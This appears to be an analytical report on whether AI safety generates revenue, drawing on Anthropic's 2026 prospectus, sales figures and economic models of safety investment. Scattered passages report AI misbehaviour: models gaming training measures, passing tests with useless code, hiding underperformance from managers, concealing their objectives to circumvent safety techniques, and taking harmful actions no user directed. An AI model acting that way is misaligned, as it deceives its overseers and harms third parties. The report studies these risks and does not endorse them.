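# Selling AI Safety: Alignment Tools, Models for Regulated Industries and Compliance as Sources of Revenue

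## What it means to sell safety

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers never intended. Much of that work happens inside companies that also sell AI. Their main product is the large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. The best models are expensive to train, so a frontier lab, a company whose models are among the most capable in the world, has to earn the money from customers or keep raising it from investors.

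Some AI companies say that safety helps them earn revenue. The best-known is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "synergies" he found between safety research and what enterprises want (enterprises being organisations that buy AI for their own work or to build into something they sell). If Amodei is right, sales will fund at least part of the safety work, and labs that do more of it will tend to grow. But a bank may sign with Anthropic only because it wants a good programming assistant and a contract its lawyers can accept, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the safety research influenced its choice.

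### Four goods under one word

Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a brochure for enterprise buyers from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), shows how many different things "safety" can mean. It offers businesses fewer unintended behaviours, a model that resists manipulation, a lower chance of regulatory fines, and Anthropic's own policy for handling dangerous AI capabilities. Not all of these benefits go to the customer.

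Predictable behaviour means that the model does what the user asked, does not invent facts (hallucinate) and does not produce harmful answers unprompted. Most of the benefit goes to the buyer, who would otherwise have to find and fix the mistakes. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's Americas business, told Kahn that the customer's question is "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" The brochure describes even the more alarming laboratory findings in these terms. Anthropic's researchers had found that models can learn to game the measures used to train them, and the company told businesses that such a model might hide its underperformance from managers.

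The buyer is not always the one who suffers when a model misbehaves, because a model that can act on other people's computers can also damage them. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first risk Anthropic listed for prospective shareholders in 2026 was that its models had taken harmful actions which "no user or third party directed".

Resistance to misuse and attack covers two kinds of case. In the first, an outsider attacks the buyer, either by talking a company's chatbot out of its rules (a jailbreak) or by hiding instructions in a document that the model will later read (a prompt injection). In the second, the user tries to use the model to cause harm. According to Kahn, customers believe Claude is harder to trick into giving instructions for a bioweapon, revealing company secrets or spewing hate speech. Keeping secrets is worth money to the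 company that owns them, and avoiding hate speech spares the company that deployed the chatbot embarrassment, while refusing to help with a bioweapon protects people with no connection to the customer.

Safeguards are any measures a developer takes against harmful use or behaviour. The most common is the guardrail, a filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. Anthropic uses other AI models as filters, excludes material such as papers on dangerous viruses from Claude's initial training data, and employs staff to investigate suspicious accounts. Kahn reports that these investigators caught Chinese hackers using Claude against infrastructure networks in Vietnam, and North Korean fraudsters using it to get jobs at American companies. This helped the Vietnamese networks and the American employers but did not directly benefit ordinary Claude customers. Strict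 enforcement can also cost the seller money. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including rival labs training their models on Claude's answers.

Selling compliance with law and contract means offering terms that let the buyer make promises to regulators, auditors and its own clients. Two common terms are zero data retention, under which the developer does not store what the customer sends or receives, and data residency, a promise to store or process data only in a named country or region. These terms help the buyer avoid fines and give it paperwork to show inspectors. Patients and account holders also benefit, to the extent that the rules protect them. The terms do not improve the model's answers, since the same model makes the same errors whether its server is in Frankfurt or Virginia.

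That leaves the risk of catastrophe, which in this field means events such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over very capable AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic as warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse or weaponise AI systems or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. Reducing this risk benefits everyone alive, and the customer is only one of those billions of people. The price leaves out the benefit to people outside the sale, which economists call an externality.

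Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is meant to address catastrophic risk by tying stronger safety measures to more dangerous capabilities. The company also presented it to businesses as a source of ethical guidelines for their own AI strategy. It is hard to see how a software firm would use rules about weapons-grade capabilities, but the firm may reasonably gain some confidence in its supplier's character from them.

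### Who the sellers are

In this report, a safety-focused developer is a company that builds AI models and presents reducing AI risk as a founding purpose. The term refers to the company's stated purpose and does not imply that its models are safer than those of other companies.

Anthropic is the clearest example. The Amodei siblings and five other employees left OpenAI to start it, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Dario Amodei has said they had no idea at first how the company would make money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of stockholders. *Form S-1* (2026), which Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no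 financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board, while the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

Readers disagree about how much this structure does for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi, a blogger who writes about AI risk, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. He also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it would sound like a normal company to investors. That complaint matters because a company that tells researchers one thing about safety and shareholders another gives both a reason to discount its claims about demand.

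Safe Superintelligence took the opposite course and has put off selling anything while it works toward its goal. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with what its website calls "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) raised the prospect of an imminent first release. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described the company by its aim and its funding, a reported $8 billion, and mentioned no product on sale. That funding is evidence of what investors expect but not of enterprise demand, since businesses have had nothing to buy.

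Holding back is common among new laboratories. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 founded over two years, of which fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. A few, such as the alignment start-up Conjecture, also describe safety as their reason for existing. (Alignment means making an AI system's actions consistent with human goals and intentions.)

OpenAI began as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity, and one could argue for counting it as a safety-focused developer. Here it counts as a rival to those developers, along with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which offer business customers some mix of guardrails and promises about data. OpenAI also publishes safety findings about its models and has started to admit outside evaluators, as Zvi mentions in *AI #195*. Buyers can therefore get safety features without going to a safety-focused developer, and it is hard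 to charge extra for features that every supplier offers.

### How the labs charge

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. A law firm that asks for a summary of a long contract pays for the tokens in both the contract and the summary. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to bring in the substantial majority of revenue for the foreseeable future.

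Price per token is an unreliable guide to what a job costs, because one model may need far fewer tokens than another to finish it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said that customers' cost per task had fallen by about 40% against the previous Opus model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company attributing the drop to "a lower price and improved efficiency". Looking for a safety premium in two companies' price lists therefore requires correcting for differences in token use.

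Labs also sell by the seat, charging a regular fee for each person with access. Individuals can buy fixed monthly subscriptions (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*), and companies buy accounts for their staff. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) gives an average of under $75 a month for enterprise Claude users who do not write code.

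The third arrangement is a sales channel in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft let their cloud customers buy Claude through accounts they already have. This lets customers skip the work of approving a new supplier. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts these sales at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The channel is expensive for Anthropic, whose sales, marketing and partnership costs came to $3.2 billion in those six months. Larger fees to resellers and other partners drove most of the rise in those costs.

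A token price covers model training, alignment research, filters and electricity. Customers cannot pay less by declining the alignment research. A lab can therefore do a great deal of safety work and sell billions of dollars' worth of tokens without having a figure for what the safety work earned.

### Three ways to earn from it

Revenue from safety is most visible when a vendor charges for safety as a separate item. Examples include alignment tools, which are software that tests, monitors, explains or constrains how a model behaves, and surcharges for keeping data in one country.

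Safety can also help a company win or keep a sale of something else. The revenue then comes from ordinary token sales at the ordinary price, and safety appears only among the buyer's reasons. Don Permezel of nCino, which makes software for banks, says in Anthropic's brochure that one of his company's first questions to suppliers was about their trust and security policy, and that Anthropic seemed ahead. He adds that the model's performance, combined with that, had "blown our minds". Nick Johnston of Salesforce told Kahn that his customers, above all in finance and health care, pushed Salesforce closer to Anthropic because they felt that the model was more secure. Both men work for companies that do business with Anthropic, and Permezel appears in its advertising, but their accounts are more specific than most of what sellers offer.

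Safety is a condition of entry when no sale can happen without it. A hospital's lawyers, for example, may refuse to sign until the supplier agrees not to store patient records. The seller can also set the condition. Anthropic runs what it calls trusted access programs, a form of vetted access in which a developer releases a capability only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. In either case, the customer is paying for the product or capability. A supplier that exceeds the hospital's requirement earns no more from that contract than one that just meets it, so this kind of condition gives suppliers little reason to do more.

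### Three tests

A single sale can involve several of these goods and more than one route, so a seller's statement that customers value safety does not show which ones are involved. Three tests narrow the possibilities.

The first question is whether buyers pay for safety, either separately or through a higher price. The best evidence would be a trust premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for a safer or more compliant product of otherwise equal quality. If a developer charges 10% more to guarantee that the same model runs inside one country, and customers pay it, the 10% measures what that guarantee is worth to them. A higher price alone doesn't show a trust premium. Kahn noted in December 2025 that rivals' models were considerably cheaper than Claude, but he said customers paid more for accuracy, since most enterprises would spend more for even a slight advantage on essential tasks.

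The next question is whether sales change when safety changes. If a bank halved its spending the month after its supplier admitted a security failure, while the model and the price stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it had been paying partly for security. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) points out that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, so such reactions could show up quickly. But clear cases are rare. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Zvi suggests several causes, including problems over data retention with its Claude Fable model, unpopular versions of Claude Opus, a strong new OpenAI model and a possible seasonal dip. The overall growth figure doesn't show how much the retention terms contributed.

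The last test is whether capability, distribution or price could explain the result instead. Sales figures don't distinguish a hospital group that chose Claude because it was available through its existing Amazon account from one that chose it for safety. Kahn says Claude has been winning customers largely because it does better at tasks they care about, particularly coding, although the headline of his article credits safety with winning over big business. The design company Figma chose Claude for one product because of the quality of its code. Price can also drive customers away. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, Anthropic warned investors that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models. Anthropic also says demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, so a jump in sales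 may mean only that new chips arrived.

This last test can hardly be applied to predictable behaviour. Jensen and her colleagues describe Claude's reliability as more or less inseparable from the work on safety, and they may be right about how the model became reliable. But a model that follows instructions and does not make things up is also a better model for its users, and any lab has reason to build one, whatever its founding purpose. Evidence that businesses pay for reliability is therefore weak evidence that they would pay anything to make a catastrophe less likely.

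## When a buyer has reason to pay for safety

The most extra a rational buyer would pay for a safer model is the loss it expects the model to prevent, leaving aside any business it might win from rivals. Suppose a company's customer-service model handles one million queries a year and makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000, such as promising a refund the company doesn't offer. If each of those 1,000 errors costs the company $200, the total is $200,000 a year. A safer model that errs once in 2,000 queries would halve that, so the company should pay at most $100,000 a year extra for it, or 10 cents a query.

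The most the company would pay is often lower. Only its own losses count, so if customers absorb half of the $200 cost of each error without complaint, the safer model is worth only $50,000 to the company. Further improvements are also worth less. Going from one error in 2,000 queries to one in 4,000 prevents 250 errors, compared with 500 for the earlier halving, even though the developer may find it harder to achieve. And if another supplier offers the same improvement, the company can bargain the price down.

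The same calculation gives a very different answer for catastrophes. Suppose a lab's safety measures cut the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million. Those measures are worth $1 million a year to the world. A large company that would bear a ten-thousandth of the loss, or $100 million, gains only $100 a year from them. The remaining $999,900 is an externality, which the lab cannot recover by charging this customer.

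A company that values a lab's safety measures at $100 will probably pay less than that, because the measures protect it whether or not it buys from that lab. It can sign with a cheaper supplier and leave others to pay. Ten thousand such companies would together value the measures at the full $1 million, but each would do best by waiting for the rest to do so. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so it ignores damage beyond the point of bankruptcy.

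### Selling fewer errors to competing firms

Labs often sell to companies that compete with one another, and competition changes how much a safer model is worth to those companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one AI developer, the provider, sells access to its language model to several rival firms. The firms might be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies face fines and lost reputation when such accidents happen, but the provider bears no direct loss.

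The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider, and after that decides how much extra safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce, and their combined output determines the prices they can charge. Everyone can see what happened at the earlier stages, so the provider chooses its training with the later fee negotiations in mind.

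Safety enters through each firm's cost of producing one unit:

c = a + b/(n_eff)^β

The term a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that training can't prevent. The term b scales the avoidable accident costs. The term n_eff is the amount of effective safety training, in data points, and β determines how fast accidents fall as the data grow. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the avoidable cost. Tsoy bases the formula's shape on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI errors shrink as training grows.

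The effective amount of training data is n_eff = k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the provider's general data carry over to the firm's business. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 data points from the provider are as useful as 100 that a travel agency collects from its own customers. But the provider's data help every customer at once.

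Each firm's target for n_eff is the level at which one more data point costs as much as it saves. The firm supplies whatever the provider has not. Until the provider alone reaches that target, more safety training by the provider does not change how safe the finished product is. Firms will still pay for it because it saves them the expense of doing the work themselves.

The provider receives only part of the saving. The negotiated fee equals the provider's cost of running the model plus a share of the firm's gain from using it, and the size of that share depends on bargaining power. Suppose more safety training would be worth $200,000 to each of five firms, or $1 million in all, and the provider has enough bargaining power to take half. It would collect $500,000, so it would turn down training that costs $600,000, although the training would leave the provider and the five firms $400,000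 better off in total. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, because the firms would gladly pay more for the extra training if they could agree to do so jointly, but separate fee negotiations give them no way to do it.

Charging by the token makes this worse. A token fee raises the cost of every sale, so the firms sell less and use the AI model less, while a flat subscription doesn't affect those decisions. With five firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones), Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider's share falls from 50% under a subscription to about 35% under a token fee. The provider therefore invests more in safety under subscriptions. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered tokens.

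The firms themselves err in the other direction. If one of those five firms cuts its accident costs by $100,000, its profit rises by about $141,000, because lower costs let it take business from the others. The other four lose about $103,000 together, so the group gains only $38,000. Each firm compares the cost of safety training with its own $141,000 gain, so all five do more of it than would maximise their joint profit. This raises the ceiling in the opening example for a buyer with close competitors, though most of the extra comes at its rivals' expense. The benefit is limited even for the firms, because each additional competitor reduces every firm's sales and therefore the level of safety it aims for.

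To judge whether firms do too much safety training from the public's point of view, Tsoy mainly uses a measure of welfare that adds profits to consumers' gains from trade. This measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix adds that harm, but including it doesn't always justify more training, because safer models lower costs, which raises output and brings more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

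A legal minimum for the finished product has no effect in this market if it is below the firms' own target. If it is above the target, firms train up to the minimum and the provider does at least as much training as before. When the minimum applies only to the provider, firms can respond by doing less training themselves. Suppose the firms aim for 100 units of effective training, and a new rule makes the provider supply 60 instead of 30. The firms cut their own contribution from 70 to 40 and the product is no safer, although the change may still save money by shifting work to the party that can do it once for every firm. Only a rule that pushes the provider past 100 makes the product safer. Very strict rules of either kind can make firms stop using the AI model or put the provider out of business. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

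In an extension of Tsoy's analysis, shifting part of the accident costs from the firms to the provider leaves safety investment and everyone's profits unchanged. Only the access fee rises, because the provider passes on its new costs. By this reasoning, a developer that agrees to cover a customer's losses is selling something close to insurance at a fair price, and the promise doesn't by itself make the AI model safer. The result depends on the provider being able to negotiate over the customer's safety training as well as the fee. Adding liability beyond what the firms already face encourages more training against avoidable accidents, but it also reduces profits. Where most accidents are unavoidable, the loss of profit can outweigh the encouragement.

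This analysis covers only what Tsoy calls lower-impact errors, which become rarer in a predictable way as training data grow. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, but the cost formula suggests that a catastrophe would affect a firm's choices only through the part of the loss that the firm itself would bear. Where outsiders would bear nearly all of it, b would be close to zero, the firms' target for safety training would fall to almost nothing, and the provider couldn't raise its fees by training against the danger. The analysis is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that no firm gains enough from AI to drive its competitors out.

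### Rules that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion about minimum standards. It analyzes one developer of a general-purpose model and one specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. The two first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level further. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety, but the cost of raising safety grows with the square of the increase, so doubling an improvement quadruples its cost.

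Their simplest case sets all the cost and revenue terms to 1. The table works it through with revenue split equally.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

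Without a rule, the specialist always adds 0.25 to the safety level it receives, so a developer that did nothing would end up with half the revenue from a poor product. If the specialist has to meet a minimum of 0.49, the developer can do nothing without that penalty, because the specialist must do all the work or earn nothing. The developer's profit rises, the specialist's nearly vanishes, and the product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way, and one near the bottom of the range cuts it by almost a quarter. When Laufer and colleagues let the two companies renegotiate the split under the 0.49 rule, final safety is still 0.49.

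The outcome differs from Tsoy's partly because the customers behave differently. Tsoy's firms have their own safety target and make up any shortfall, so a minimum below that target changes nothing. The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds a fixed amount of safety, so the final level falls if the developer does less. The timing of negotiations also matters. Tsoy's provider trains its model before negotiating, so neglecting safety reduces its fees, while in Laufer and colleagues' model the parties agree on the revenue split first. Enterprise buyers that have demanding standards and can renegotiate are closer to Tsoy's firms. A small software company that builds on somebody else's model and accepts the listed price may be closer to the specialist.

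The bottom row of the table shows why a lab might want regulation. Both companies earn more when both face a minimum, but a promise alone can't secure that gain. If the developer voluntarily built safety up to 0.5, the specialist would add its usual 0.25, and the developer's profit would drop to 0.125, below what it earns without any rule. A law that binds both lets each rely on the other to meet the minimum. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. Their result assumes that revenue rises with safety, and therefore that somebody is willing to pay for it.

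### When safety costs performance

Customers might instead choose the most capable model and punish a lab only when it causes a scandal. *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) studies this possibility with an established company and a newcomer. Each company trains a simple statistical model and decides what share of its data to label for performance and what share for safety. The two aims partly conflict, so more safety means worse performance. A company's reputation suffers if its model falls below a certain level of safety, and that level is higher for the established company.

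*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives two reasons for the difference. Laws and policies put stricter requirements on companies that use a lot of computing power, and the public is more likely to discover failures in a model that many people use.

In the paper's model, a newcomer needs only a finite amount of data to match the established company's performance, even if the established company has unlimited data. This is because the established company's safety standard keeps its performance below the best possible, and a newcomer that ignores safety can catch up. When both companies have limited data, the newcomer's advantage grows with the size of the established company. When the model uses a figure for how quickly language models improve with data, the newcomer's data needs grow in three stages. While the established company's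 dataset is small, the newcomer has to match every tenfold increase with a tenfold increase of its own. In a fairly narrow middle range, it needs only about 5.6 times as much data for each tenfold increase. Beyond that, it needs hardly any more.

Safety is only a constraint in this market, because nobody pays extra for it and a lab with a stricter standard can lose customers to one with a looser standard. The stricter standard comes from a lab's size and the scrutiny it receives, but a safety-focused developer that invites the public to hold it to its promises might be in a similar position. Customers would then notice its lapses quickly but be slow to reward its good conduct.

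How much this matters depends on how far safety and performance conflict. The more closely they agree, the more data the newcomer needs, and if they agreed perfectly its advantage would disappear. Amodei's claim of synergies depends on this agreement. Safety and performance agree closely when the aim is to stop a model from inventing facts. They agree less when the aim is to make it refuse to help with dangerous biology, because the same filters can block legitimate researchers. Tsoy treats the balance between safety and usefulness as already settled, so additional safety training never makes the AI model less useful.

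### Claims that buyers can't check

Buyers can pay for safety only to the extent that they can recognise it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars, which Americans call "lemons" when they are bad. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls with it.

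The same can happen to claims about AI. Suppose the company with a million queries is choosing among suppliers, half of which offer the safer model and half the ordinary one, but all of which advertise the safer one. The company would pay $100,000 more for the safer model, but because it can't tell the suppliers apart, it has an even chance of getting it and will pay only $50,000 more. If the safer model costs its developer an extra $70,000 per customer, honest suppliers lose $20,000 on each sale, while the others collect the extra $50,000 without bearing that cost. Honest suppliers stop offering the safer model, buyers learn to expect the ordinary one, and the premium falls to zero. The buyer and seller miss a sale that would have left them $30,000 better off in total.

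A company can try a model on its own work before it signs, but comparing how often models make rare errors takes a lot of testing. In a sample of 1,000 queries, the company would expect about one error from the ordinary model and half an error from the safer one, too few to tell them apart. With 10,000 queries the expected numbers are ten and five, and chance could still hide the difference. Promises about data are harder to check, because the customer can't see what the developer has deleted from its servers. Nobody can test by trial whether a lab has reduced the yearly risk of catastrophe by one in a million. The market for lemons is therefore a bigger problem for the kind of safety that benefits outsiders most.

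*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports a user study in which people choose among good and bad AI systems, with different amounts of information about them. With no disclosure, they have to learn from repeated choices. Some of the bad systems score well on outside tests, as a real system might do well on a public benchmark and then fail in use. The paper argues that even a simple badge can steer people away from bad systems, provided that a low rating reliably identifies them. A badge that sellers award themselves wouldn't meet that condition, which is the argument for independent certification.

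### The race to the top

Anthropic has long used the phrase "race to the top" for the effect it hopes to have on other labs. Its reasoning is that if it shows that safety wins customers, competitors will copy its practices to avoid losing business, and standards will rise even at labs with no special interest in safety. On this view, a modest safety premium at one company could do a great deal of good, mainly through its effect on other labs.

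Customer demand will push AI labs to match a safer competitor only if customers notice differences in safety and move their spending because of them. The other labs must also understand why they are losing sales, and copying the safer lab must cost them less than the lost business. If customers choose mainly on performance, as Jagadeesan and colleagues assume, competition instead pushes labs to be less strict, because stricter labs lose customers.

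The first lab to lower its error rate can charge a premium only until a rival catches up, so faster copying benefits the public but reduces the lab's return on its research. Suppose a lab has 1,000 customers like the one in the opening example, and each pays the full $100,000 a year for the lower error rate. The lab earns an extra $100 million a year until a rival offers the same error rate at the ordinary price. Customers then have no reason to pay the premium, though they still avoid the errors. If the rival takes six months to catch up, the lab collects $50 million in premiums. If the research cost $80 million, the lab has lost $30 million, even though the research continues to save its customers $100 million a year.

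A leader might still come out ahead if it improved faster than others could copy it, or if customers found it expensive to change suppliers. Tsoy examines the second case in an appendix on markets with several providers. When switching is costly, competition lowers the fees providers can charge but leaves their safety investment unchanged, because each provider still shares in the gains it creates for its existing customers. When switching is free, providers undercut one another until none earns anything from serving customers. So a race to the top can continue without a large trust premium, but it needs customers who stay with their providers. A lab could also continue at a loss because it cares about the result, in which case its investors pay for the safety.

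There is some evidence of imitation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, these documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The count is compatible with a race to the top, but it doesn't show that customers led the companies to publish them. The same report notes that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn such practices into legal requirements, so companies may have been preparing for regulation. Publishing a framework also costs much less than holding back a profitable model to comply with it, and most of these commitments remain voluntary.

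Even if competition on safety worked, it would push rivals to improve only the kinds of safety their customers pay for. A competitor would have a sales reason to match a lower rate of refund errors, worth up to $100,000 a year to one buyer, but almost no sales reason to match protection against catastrophe, worth $100 to the same buyer. A lab that spends money on protection against catastrophe can't count on the market to make its rivals do the same, so it has a commercial reason to want a law that requires it. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that a newcomer needs more data the closer its safety standard is to the established company's, so a common standard would remove much of a less strict rival's advantage. The same law would make it harder for new companies to compete, which gives a large lab a motive to support it whether or not it cares about safety.

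## Safety reputation and the sale of general-purpose models

Anthropic's sales are the best test of whether customers shift their spending to a safer lab. The company took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and more than seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026, and its leaders say that safety helped. Outsiders had little evidence for judging that claim until October 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus, followed a week later by an amendment. The two documents contain enough numbers to check parts of the claim.

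### From research to revenue

The claim is that research meant to keep AI from doing harm also produces a model that does what its user intends and is harder for outsiders to manipulate. Cautious firms such as banks and insurers notice this, choose the model and then give it more and more work. Because most of them pay by the token, Anthropic's revenue rises with their use.

The first step works best where the researcher and the customer worry about the same fault. Suppose a model that writes software learns during training to pass automatic tests with code that does nothing useful. A safety researcher studies this habit because a much more capable model that deceives its overseers could be dangerous, while an engineering manager dislikes it because the software doesn't work. Training that removes the habit serves both. Other safety research has no such customer. Whether a future model would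 hide its aims from its developers may matter a great deal, but the answer wouldn't noticeably affect the engineering manager's product this year.

Anthropic doesn't draw this distinction when it addresses customers. It tells enterprise buyers in an information sheet that models' decisions may become harder to understand as the models improve, and that its research keeps AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises". Amodei told Fortune, "Businesses value trust and reliability."

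Anthropic is more guarded in its prospectus of 26 October 2026. Companies word prospectuses more carefully than brochures because investors can sue over misleading statements in them. Anthropic discusses the commercial appeal of its safety positioning only "to the extent enterprises are attracted" by it, which leaves open how many enterprises are attracted and how much they spend.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning to investors that Claude models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company adds that its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result". Customers who choose Claude because it is predictable usually don't know that they depend on these measurements.

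Another warning concerns the second step, in which buyers tell a careful lab from a careless one. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and hurt Anthropic's business, even if its models weren't involved. If buyers could easily rank the labs, an accident at a rival should send some of them to Anthropic. The warning doesn't mention this possible gain, but the omission proves little because companies use this part of a prospectus to list what could go wrong. Still, the warning fits the market for lemons, where buyers who can't tell sellers apart treat them all as average.

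### What the revenue figures show

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, up 1,089% on the year before, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Bloomberg then reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, and the amended prospectus of 2 November replaced that with $16.96 billion. The table gives quarterly figures from the amended prospectus, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and in *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. The figure for late 2025 is the full year's revenue minus that of the first nine months.

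| Quarter | Revenue | Change on previous quarter | Safety events |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | | |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | +48% | |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | +132% | Pentagon dispute begins; Anthropic drops its pause pledge |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +144% | |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | +47% | Anthropic discloses intrusions by its models |

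One clue to the cause of this growth is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which its prospectus put at about 900% at the end of September. This measure compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, including those who have since cut back or left. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that customers who spent $100 a year ago now spend roughly $900.

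Total revenue rose about thirteenfold (1,200%) over the same twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If the two figures cover the same customers and period, about nine-thirteenths of current revenue, or 70%, comes from customers who were already buying a year ago. A bank in that group had approved Anthropic's security before it did most of its spending. A reputation for safety can explain why the bank approved Claude, but not why it then spent nine times as much.

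The obvious explanation for the growth in spending is the amount of work the models can do. Sacra points out that an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may call the model repeatedly while it reads files, edits them and runs tests. Spending can therefore grow without any new users. Metered use brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Trust could still play a part, because a firm will leave an agent to work alone for hours only if it expects the agent to behave well. But that trust comes from the firm's own experience with the model, and any lab whose agents finished the job could earn it.

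Anthropic also disclosed that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Most spending therefore moved quickly to new models, although a cautious firm that had spent months validating one Claude model might be expected to switch slowly. Firms may trust Anthropic enough to accept each new model as it arrives, and their approvals may cover the supplier rather than a particular model. The figure shows that customers want the newest model, but not why they want it from Anthropic. It does mean that a lab with a good reputation and an outdated model would lose its revenue within months.

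There are signs of this in how customers behave between releases. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new models change which is better at a task. Zvi, who writes about AI risk for a living, partly blamed unpopular models for Anthropic's slow third quarter, and expected an impressive fourth because Claude Opus 5.5 had put the company back in front on model quality.

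Programming accounts for much of the demand. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, went on sale in February 2025. A year later, when announcing a $30 billion funding round, Anthropic (2026) said that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since the start of 2026 and that enterprises supplied more than half of the product's revenue. It attributed its expansion into financial analysis, sales and cybersecurity to "the same capabilities that make Claude exceptional for coding".

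ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million apiece. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer exceeded 10%, but the five largest together still supplied about a quarter. Total revenue therefore depends heavily on a few firms' preferences, which makes it harder to explain simply by enterprise caution. Outsiders don't know what those firms asked about safety before they signed.

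Sacra counts about 40 million smaller customers, who supplied 26% of revenue over the past year, or around $230 each on average. Few of them have a compliance department. The firms that might run a security review are mostly among the 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 and supplied the other 74%. There were about 950 such customers a year earlier, though many of the newcomers are probably existing customers whose spending grew past the threshold.

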